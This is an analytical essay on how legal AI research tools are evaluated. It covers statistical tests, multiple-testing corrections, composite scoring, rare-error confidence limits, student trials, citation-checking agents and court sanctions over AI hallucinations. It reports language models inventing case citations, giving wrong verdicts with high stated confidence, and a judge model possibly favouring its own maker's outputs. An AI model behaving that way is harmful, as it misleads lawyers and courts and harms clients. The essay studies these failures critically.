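The sign test avoids this problem by counting only wins and losses. B won seven of the eight queries that weren't ties, which gives a p-value of 0.070 under any labelling. But the sign test ignores the size of a win, so it often needs more queries to detect a real difference. An evaluator could report both tests. If they agree, the spacing of the grades probably doesn't matter much.

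The signed-rank test also works best when the differences are spread symmetrically. Suppose A beats B by one grade on 20 queries, B beats A by three grades on eight, and the rest are ties. B has the higher average grade, but the sign test favours A (p = 0.036). The signed-rank test shows almost no difference, because the rank totals are 210 for A and 196 for B. If the grades measure hallucination and B's eight wins are cases where A invented a statute, most lawyers would prefer B.

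*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), a critique of the test's use in search research, argues that when the differences between two systems are not symmetrically distributed, the test detects that asymmetry rather than a better system. A low p-value is still evidence that the systems behave differently, but it may not show which one is better on average. Pradhan and colleagues chose the test because their grades were skewed, but the symmetry assumption applies to the differences between the systems, and they do not report the shape of those differences.

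### Correcting for several dimensions

Testing several dimensions raises the chance of a false alarm. If two systems are equally good on six independent measures, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0083. This makes false alarms rare but also misses many real differences.

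Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed the less strict aim of limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The table applies this method to six invented p-values.

| Rank | P-value | Threshold | Adjusted p-value |
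|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.400 |

The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the first four results count as significant, including the third, which misses its own threshold. Only the first would be significant under a Bonferroni correction, and five would be significant with no correction.

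Most software reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. The software multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If a result further down the list has a smaller adjusted value, the software uses that value, which is why the third value is 0.045 and not 0.054.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the method with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, which was above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 but within theirs. They argued that a doctor's overall preference for a treatment can be right even if one of the several findings behind it is false. That reasoning suits a publisher choosing between versions on many qualities, but is less suited to a firm that cares about only one, such as hallucination, because the finding on that quality could be the false one. Such a firm would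 do better to name the quality before the test and base its decision on that result.

The proof also assumes that the tests are independent, but grades for the same answer rarely are. An answer that leaves out half the law loses marks for completeness and probably for correctness. *MultipleTesting.com* (Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy, 2021) cites simulations in which corrections performed reasonably well with weak positive correlations. It also describes a stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, that holds under any kind of dependence.

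### Bloomberg's two systems

Pradhan and colleagues applied both methods to two systems at Bloomberg Law. System A, the older one, used BM25 search and an open-source model. System B had improved retrieval and used GPT-4. Both answered the same 117 anonymised queries from users including practising attorneys and librarians. GPT-4o graded the answers ten times per query, and the majority vote determined the grade.

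| Measure | Better system | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | B | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Relevance | B | 0.036 |
| Correctness | B | Below 0.05 |
| Readability | A | 0.020 |
| Extrinsic hallucinations | A | 0.020 |
| Inaccurate hallucinations | Neither | Above 0.05 |

The paper does not define the two hallucination measures. "Extrinsic" usually describes a statement that goes beyond the source text, whether or not it is true.

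Three of the results are close to the threshold. Pradhan and colleagues seem to have tested each measure in both directions, which would make 12 tests. The two tests of each measure are strongly dependent on each other, so the original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not cover them. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version would multiply the adjusted p-values by about 3.1, raising the value for relevance to 0.11 and the values for both of A's wins to about 0.06. Completeness would remain significant by a wide margin. The stricter version is often too cautious, so this does not refute the three results, but they need to be repeated on new queries.

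Pradhan and colleagues do not report effect sizes, average grades or how many queries each system won. A reader can infer something about the size of the difference only for completeness. If they used the normal approximation, a p-value that small requires B to have been more complete on at least about 80 of the 117 queries. The p-value does not show whether B was usually ahead by one grade or by three.

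The p-values for the other measures could come from very different results. Suppose every difference is one grade. If A does better on eight queries and ties on the other 109, the unadjusted p-value is 0.008. It is about the same, 0.01, if A wins 62, loses 36 and ties 19. In the first case, A does better on 7% of queries and worse on none. In the second, switching to A would raise the grade on 53% of queries and lower it on 31%.

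The rank-biserial correlation, a common effect size for this test, would not solve the problem. It is the difference between the two rank totals divided by their sum, which gives 1.00 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The rare advantage gets the highest possible value because the calculation leaves out ties. Publishing the number of wins, losses and ties, with the size of each difference, would be more informative.

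*Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation of the correspondence* gives a similar example from medical research, comparing patients' and physicians' satisfaction ratings on six items. The signed-rank test was significant for all six, even after a Bonferroni correction, although the median difference was zero for each.

The judge is another reason for caution, because GPT-4o and the model that wrote B's answers both come from OpenAI. Repeated grading reduces random variation but can strengthen a consistent bias. Suppose the judge is slightly biased toward GPT-4's style and picks B in 60% of runs when two answers are equally good. Over ten runs, B would win the majority on 63% of such queries and A on 17%, with the rest tied. Repeated grading would therefore raise B's share of decided queries from 60% to 79%.

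A won on two measures despite any such bias, and self-preference is a less likely explanation for its wins than for B's. However, Bloomberg had compared GPT-4o with human raters only on search relevance. A second judge model from another company would have been a useful check. When *BenGER* changed the judge, the order of 12 systems held up but their scores moved, so rankings may depend less on the choice of judge than scores do.

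Pradhan and colleagues compared only two systems, which is too few to support their conclusion that legal RAG systems have inherent trade-offs between precision and presentation. The systems also differed in both retrieval and language model, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The hallucination result may have arisen because B's more complete answers contained more claims, and so had more chances to go beyond their sources. Grading hallucinations per claim as well as per answer could test this.

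### Rare failures in a small test

Pradhan and colleagues consider 117 queries realistic for the industry and suitable for their statistical methods. That sample size is reasonable for detecting common differences, such as those in completeness, but much too small for rare, severe failures such as an invented deadline.

Suppose a system makes no severe error in 117 queries. Its true error rate could still be well above zero, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, show how to calculate an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

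Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool makes no severe errors on 117 queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on its severe error rate is 2.5%. A common shortcut, 3/n, where n is the number of queries, gives 2.6%. At a rate of 2.5%, a tool that answers 10,000 questions a month would make about 250 severe errors a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 queries without a severe error. To show that it is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995.

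These limits assume that the test queries resemble a random sample of real ones and that the judge finds every severe error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials that report no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the judge in a legal evaluation catches only half of the severe errors, finding none in 117 queries is consistent with a true rate as high as 5.1%.

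Comparing two systems on rare errors is harder still. Suppose A makes no severe errors in 117 queries and B makes five, which is 4% of its answers. If all the other grades match, the exact p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.063, so the difference is not significant even before correcting for multiple tests. A sixth error by B would lower the p-value to 0.031.

Skewed grades may explain why Bloomberg found no significant difference between the two systems in inaccurate hallucinations. This measure was the most skewed of the six, which suggests that most answers got the same grade and few queries could separate the systems. Menyhart and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The test could have missed a difference that matters to lawyers.

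If an evaluator chooses queries that tend to cause severe errors, such as questions about deadlines with little-known exceptions, the same number of queries will produce more failures, which makes systems easier to compare. These failure rates apply only to that kind of question, so the evaluator still needs a random sample of real queries to estimate how often users will encounter failures.

### When one score combines everything

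Bloomberg's results leave a buyer with three measures on which B is better and two on which A is. Many evaluators avoid this outcome by combining the dimensions into one score. Vals AI does this with a weighted average of its three criteria. With each criterion scaled to its maximum, the formula is:

Score = 50% × accuracy/3 + 40% × authoritativeness/3 + 10% × appropriateness/2

The table applies it to four possible answers.

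| Answer | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every respect | 3 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Right conclusion with small faults, some wrong citations, too long | 2 | 1 | 1 | 52% |
| Wrong conclusion, ideal citations, clearly written | 0 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| Right conclusion with small faults, no citations, clearly written | 2 | 0 | 2 | 43% |

The wrong answer earns half the available score, which is more than a broadly correct answer without sources. Vals AI does not publish its scaling, but applying the weights to the raw points would give a similar score of 48%. A tool can produce such an answer by finding the right statute and misreading it, and a user who trusts the good citations without checking the statute may not notice the mistake.

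The choice of weights doesn't always affect the ranking. In the Vals study, Counsel Stack had the highest score on all three criteria and the lawyers had the lowest, so any set of positive weights would rank Counsel Stack first and the lawyers last. Weights matter when different systems do better on different criteria. ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy but scored 6 points lower on authoritativeness. That gap lowers its overall score by 2.4 points when authoritativeness has a weight of 40%, and would lower it by 1.2 points at 20%.

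An average can also favour a system that is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose system P gives 80 perfect answers and 20 that reach the wrong conclusion but have ideal citations and presentation. System Q gives 100 answers that reach the right conclusion with small errors, so each gets a 2 for accuracy and full marks on the other dimensions.

| Method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 90% | 83% |
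| Answers with at least a 2 for accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Weighted average, with zero for any wrong conclusion | 80% | 83% |
| Average accuracy reported separately | 80% | 67% |

P wins by the first and last methods, and Q by the other two.

A weighted average reflects every improvement. If a developer raises many answers from a 2 to a 3, the average rises, while a pass rate with a minimum of 2 stays the same. The weights are also public, so others can object to them or substitute their own. But an average lets good presentation make up for legal errors, and it treats the steps between ordinal grades as equal.

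A minimum threshold prevents that compensation, since an answer with a 0 for accuracy fails however good its citations are. It also suits ordinal grades, because raters only have to decide whether an answer is above or below the threshold. However, a small change in strictness can move many answers across it. This is a concern when the judge is a language model, because *BenGER* found that changing the judge shifted the level of scores. The paper reports pass rates at a threshold of 50 points out of 100 both before and after correcting for each judge's strictness, so readers can see how much the correction changes them.

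A veto is narrower than a threshold. It cancels all credit for an answer with a specified fault, such as the unsupported deadlines in Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal, while everything else is still graded by the average. This lets evaluators give severe errors the weight they deserve without failing an answer for an ordinary weakness. But a mistaken veto cancels all credit for a good answer, so a perfect system scores 95% if the judge wrongly vetoes 5% of sound answers.

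Some buyers might instead reject a system after a single severe error, but the result would then depend on the size of the test. A system that fails severely on 1% of queries has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30 queries and a 31% chance of passing one of 117, so a vendor would have an incentive to prefer the smaller test. Setting a maximum severe error rate, and requiring the upper confidence limit of the system's estimated rate to fall below it, would remove that incentive.

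Reporting each dimension separately lets buyers decide which ones matter to them. A firm whose lawyers open every cited case may accept more hallucinations in return for completeness, while a public legal advice service may not. But separate averages can still mislead. P has a higher average accuracy than Q even though a fifth of P's conclusions are wrong, so readers also need the number of answers at each grade. Vendors can also advertise only the dimension on which their product did best, which is harder with a single score fixed in advance.

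The methods work better together. An evaluator could publish the full distribution of grades for each dimension, set a minimum for correctness, and use a weighted average only to compare systems that meet it. Setting the minimum and the weights before seeing the results matters as much as the choice of method, because an evaluator who sets them afterwards could make either P or Q win.

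## What a test score tells a lawyer who relies on the tool

A lawyer who relies on a research tool needs to know how often its mistakes will reach a client or a court. A test score gives only part of the answer, because the lawyer also reads the tool's output and may catch the mistake. If f is the share of answers with a serious error, and c is the share of those errors that the user catches, then:

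Share of answers with an uncaught error = f × (1 − c)

Evaluators of legal research tools usually measure how often a tool makes serious errors, but not how often its users catch them. Suppose tool X makes a serious error in 15% of its answers, and its wary users catch 90% of those errors. Only 1.5% of its answers contain an uncaught error. Tool Y makes a serious error in only 5% of its answers, but its users trust it more and catch only half of them, so 2.5% of its answers contain an uncaught error.

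Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, adds the severity of errors as a third quantity and argues that legal AI lacks adequate evidence on all three. Existing studies measured particular tools at one point in time, so even f may be out of date by the time a lawyer reads it.

### From the tested product to the one on sale

Vendors often object that a test describes an old version of their product. LexisNexis withdrew from Vals AI's first study of legal tools, which came out in February 2025 and covered tasks other than research. In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), the company said that an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". Vals AI collected answers for its later research study in July 2025 and published the results in October. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research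 is out* predicted the same complaint about that study.

New versions of a tool are not always better. Bloomberg's newer system gave more complete answers than the old one, but it did worse on readability and on one kind of hallucination. An old score is therefore weak evidence about a new version, which may be better or worse.

Vendors influence which results the public sees. In 2024 Thomson Reuters at first refused to let Magesh and colleagues test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. The legal publisher vLex withdrew its research tool, Vincent AI, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Artificial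 Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that a well-known brand has more to lose from a narrow defeat than a small company does.

Vendors' advertising changes over time too. Pacifici (2026), in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, describes a tracker by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin that compares vendors' past and current claims about hallucinations.

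Test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up and none of the products' guided workflows. A lawyer can add a missing fact, ask for a second search or question a doubtful citation. Seven times in the study, a product returned nothing because of a technical fault, and a lawyer would have tried again. But real questions are less tidy than test questions. The study also had no questions about preparing material for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on it, told Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the big problems in that area.

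### Trials with law students

A randomised trial can measure the tool and its user together, because graders see the finished work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first such trial of legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

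In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested a RAG tool, the 2024 version of Vincent AI. They compared it with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and with working without AI. The 127 participants, all law students at Michigan and Minnesota, each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, in a random arrangement.

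LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results:

| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. With o1-preview, students also analysed the law in more depth on three tasks. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, so a firm can't infer from the higher grades that the students got the law right more often.

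The hallucination counts are encouraging for RAG but small. If each student did two tasks with each tool, there were 254 assignments per tool, and Vincent's three hallucinations amount to about one per 85 assignments. If the two tools were equally reliable, 14 hallucinations would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time by chance. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent hallucinated about as often as students without AI.

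This does not contradict the much higher rates in the Stanford test, which used other tools and deliberately hard questions. The trial also counted hallucinations only in finished work, so it does not show how many of Vincent's errors the students removed.

A later Minnesota trial tested whether relying on AI early in a project weakens a student's own reasoning. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students wrote a memo summarising a package of legal materials, answered questions on the materials, and wrote a second memo applying them to a set of facts. One of the two groups, the control, had no AI for any of these tasks. The other had AI only for the first memo, but it also did better than the control group on the next two tasks, which both groups completed without AI.

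All the students then revised their second memo with AI. The weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. A grade depends partly on luck, so the highest-graded memos would tend to do worse on a second grading, and the lowest-graded ones better, even if the memos had not changed. No group revised without AI, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the pattern came from the tool, or whether good lawyers should keep AI away from finished work.

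These trials are better evidence about real use than a test of the tool alone, but all the participants were students. Practising lawyers know more law, work under different time pressure and may check a tool's answers less after months of good results.

### Which answers users check

Lawyers often describe their checking as thorough, but they may not always do it. In the interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), all the public defenders stressed the need for human verification, and one reported always checking the citations in an AI answer. But people in interviews describe what they intend to do, and lawyers who have filed false citations sometimes tell the court that they had no time to check.

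Encountering fabricated citations may make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they check AI citations against a law report. Students who had met fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who had met none. The students rated themselves and were not a random sample. The causation could also run the other way, since people who check more find more fabrications.

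If the pattern is real, users may check less as a tool improves, because they meet fewer errors. In the formula above, c would then fall along with f, and some of the benefit of the better score would be lost.

John and colleagues found many confident errors, which suggests that users can't rely on a tool's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. They gave three consumer systems 60 contract-law problems and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases. Perplexity, which retrieves web pages before answering, made nine such errors, and ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 made four. The researchers told the systems to rule like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated the confidence scores.

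Checking a random sample is not enough either. If a brief contains 20 citations, two of them false, a lawyer who checks five at random has only a 45% chance of finding at least one false citation. Checking unfamiliar names first would help catch invented cases, but not a famous case that the tool has described incorrectly.

Even a lawyer who opens every citation can miss what the answer left out. Williams notes that finding a missing authority means redoing the research the tool was supposed to replace. A New York judge has complained that AI-written filings ignored appellate decisions the court had to follow.

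### Software that checks citations

Some of the checking could be automated, and it is still needed with newer models. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, based on real filings with AI errors. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference.

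About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate, and a 53% chance at the 6.57% rate. These rates do not count citations to real cases that fail to support the point, so the full error rates would be higher. They also describe general chatbot models, so they cannot be used as estimates for legal research tools.

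Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could find such errors. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are short statements of a case's holding that language models had written for an earlier study. There are five types of error:

| Error | What is wrong | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
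|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No case has this reference | 100% | 94% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right but the page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words differ from those in the opinion | 95% | 72% |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the statement | 83% | 66% |

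GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing its own next step. It could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), search the web, or open an opinion and search its text. It kept a running list of the citations it had confirmed and averaged 15 steps per excerpt. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, ran the Opus 4.8 model.

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. This is its recall (R). Its F1 score was only 55.0%. Precision (P), here the share of its flags that were right, follows from these two figures:

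P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 41%

For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 found 84, missed 16 and raised about 122 false alarms, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 34 hours, including about 20 hours on text that was correct.

Claude Code made the opposite trade-off. For every 100 errors, it found only 63 but raised only about 20 false alarms, which gave it the best F1 score in the test, 68.8%. GPT-5 would find 21 or 22 more errors but raise about 103 more false alarms. Checking those would take nearly 50 minutes for each additional error found, which seems worthwhile for a brief that could bring sanctions. But a tired reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss a real error, and the benchmark does not measure this.

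False alarms would probably outnumber real errors by more in practice than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. The published figures imply that GPT-5 raised roughly 385 false alarms on a test set with about 1,000 correct citations. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations, five of them wrong, would get about 39 flags, and only four would point to real errors. The check would still be useful, because a lawyer who reviewed all the flags would have about 60 unflagged citations left, each with roughly a 1% chance of being wrong. This rough estimate assumes that each flag concerns a different citation.

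Better access to legal databases would remove some false alarms. The test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of these as hallucinated, apparently because it treated their absence from one database as proof that they were made up. GPT-5 looked for other sources and flagged 25%. Missing data also explains many of the missed pincites, since official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis.

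A lawyer still has work to do when such software reports no errors. None of the five error types covers a case that a higher court has overruled or one from the wrong jurisdiction, and CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law. The abortion answer that cited *Reynolds*, for example, could have passed. Most of the planted errors were also artificial, and the median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

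Newer models have since replaced the main ones in these tests. Demir was testing GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Current models may well check citations better, but the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is a reason to measure how well they do so before relying on them.

### False citations in court

Charlotin also keeps a public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. Williams cites a count of over 2,293. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. A check that only confirms each case exists would have missed those citations.

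The count shows that false citations remain a problem, but it can't show how often AI research fails, because no one knows how many filings relied on AI and contained no errors. Use has also grown quickly. In a study of 1,600 federal complaints cited by Williams, software flagged about 1% as containing AI-written text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. The number of incidents could therefore rise even if each user became more careful. Courts and opponents also find invented cases more easily than misread ones, so the 42% probably understates how common misuse is.

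Some of the cases involve products made for legal research. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal court in New York considered filings whose author admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for statements of law without checking them. Demir, citing the court's order of 2 October 2026, does not report whether the tool misstated the law or the author misused a correct answer. Either way, access to a reliable database did not help an author who did not check the statements.

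It is often unclear which tool was at fault. Kevins (2026) ruled in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* after a sanctions hearing about a brief in a New York building dispute. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that a junior lawyer had apparently used AI to research and write the brief without checking the result. The supervising lawyer believed that the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, but that does not establish that the junior lawyer used it. In another case, a federal court in Washington suspected a litigant of using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, because the brief cited "case text" from it. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* lists that case and *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which lawyers had used several AI tools. Their briefs contained nine incorrect citations,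 and the court awarded the other side $31,100.

Clients can suffer more than their lawyers from false citations. In a trademark dispute, New York lawyer Steven Feldman repeatedly filed documents with invented cases or misattributed quotations. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that Judge Failla entered default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case without a decision on its merits.

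Responsibility also extends to lawyers who did not write the text. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. One was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

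### What lawyers have a duty to check

Lawyers' duties determine how much they can rely on a good score. In the United States, the American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 set a national baseline in 2024. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case, including parties without a lawyer. New York adopted a policy in 2026 with a model rule that individual judges may apply.

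Other rules are still proposals. The State Bar of California has proposed a change to its rule on honesty towards courts, and public comment closed in August 2026. The Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to its own amendments in June. In England, the High Court addressed the question in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025, after lawyers had cited invented cases to the courts.

| Source | What it asks of the lawyer | Dimension it bears on |
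|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Understand the tool's limits, and check its output as the tool and task require | All four, task by task |
| Rule 11 | After reasonable inquiry, make only arguments based on existing law or a serious case for changing it | Correctness, including unsettled law |
| New York model rule | Review the filing and ensure that it contains no fabricated material | Hallucination, mainly invented sources |
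| California proposal | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | Hallucination, including false support |
| Texas proposal | Represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Hallucination, including false support |
| *Ayinde* | Check AI research against authoritative sources before using it | Hallucination and correctness |

A good score does little to reduce a lawyer's duty to check the citations in a filing. Demir notes that courts expect lawyers to read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. A low error rate, such as one invented case in 10,000, does not excuse a lawyer who cites an invented case without reading it.

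For other work, Opinion 512, as Williams quotes it, allows a lawyer to check less when earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion does not specify how much testing is enough, and a lawyer's own trial will seldom be large enough to prove much. If a lawyer tries 30 questions and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same calculation that gave 2.5% for 117 queries. The trial's results also become outdated when the vendor changes the model.

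Williams therefore objects that these rules leave evaluation to the people least able to do it. Under New York's guidance, legal aid programmes are even expected to track their own error rates. Independent studies do exist, including the Stanford and Vals studies, but a lawyer will rarely find an independent result for the current version of a particular tool on a particular kind of task. The New York state bar association overstates this gap when it says that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

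Most of the duties in the table concern what a filing contains, so they put less pressure on lawyers to look for missing authorities. A filing that overlooks a controlling case doesn't break a rule against fabrication, although the lawyer may have breached the general duty of competence. A test score is most useful for judging the risk of such omissions. If a tool often misses controlling authorities on test questions involving several jurisdictions, a lawyer has good reason to run a separate search on similar questions, even when every citation in the tool's answer is sound.

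People without a lawyer have the same duties under Rule 11 and, where a judge applies it, the New York model rule, but they often lack the means to carry them out. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search and that the free ones are incomplete, so an American court could not assume that anyone can easily check whether a case exists. In Canada, where CanLII provides a free public database of court decisions from the whole country, one tribunal observed that this check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".
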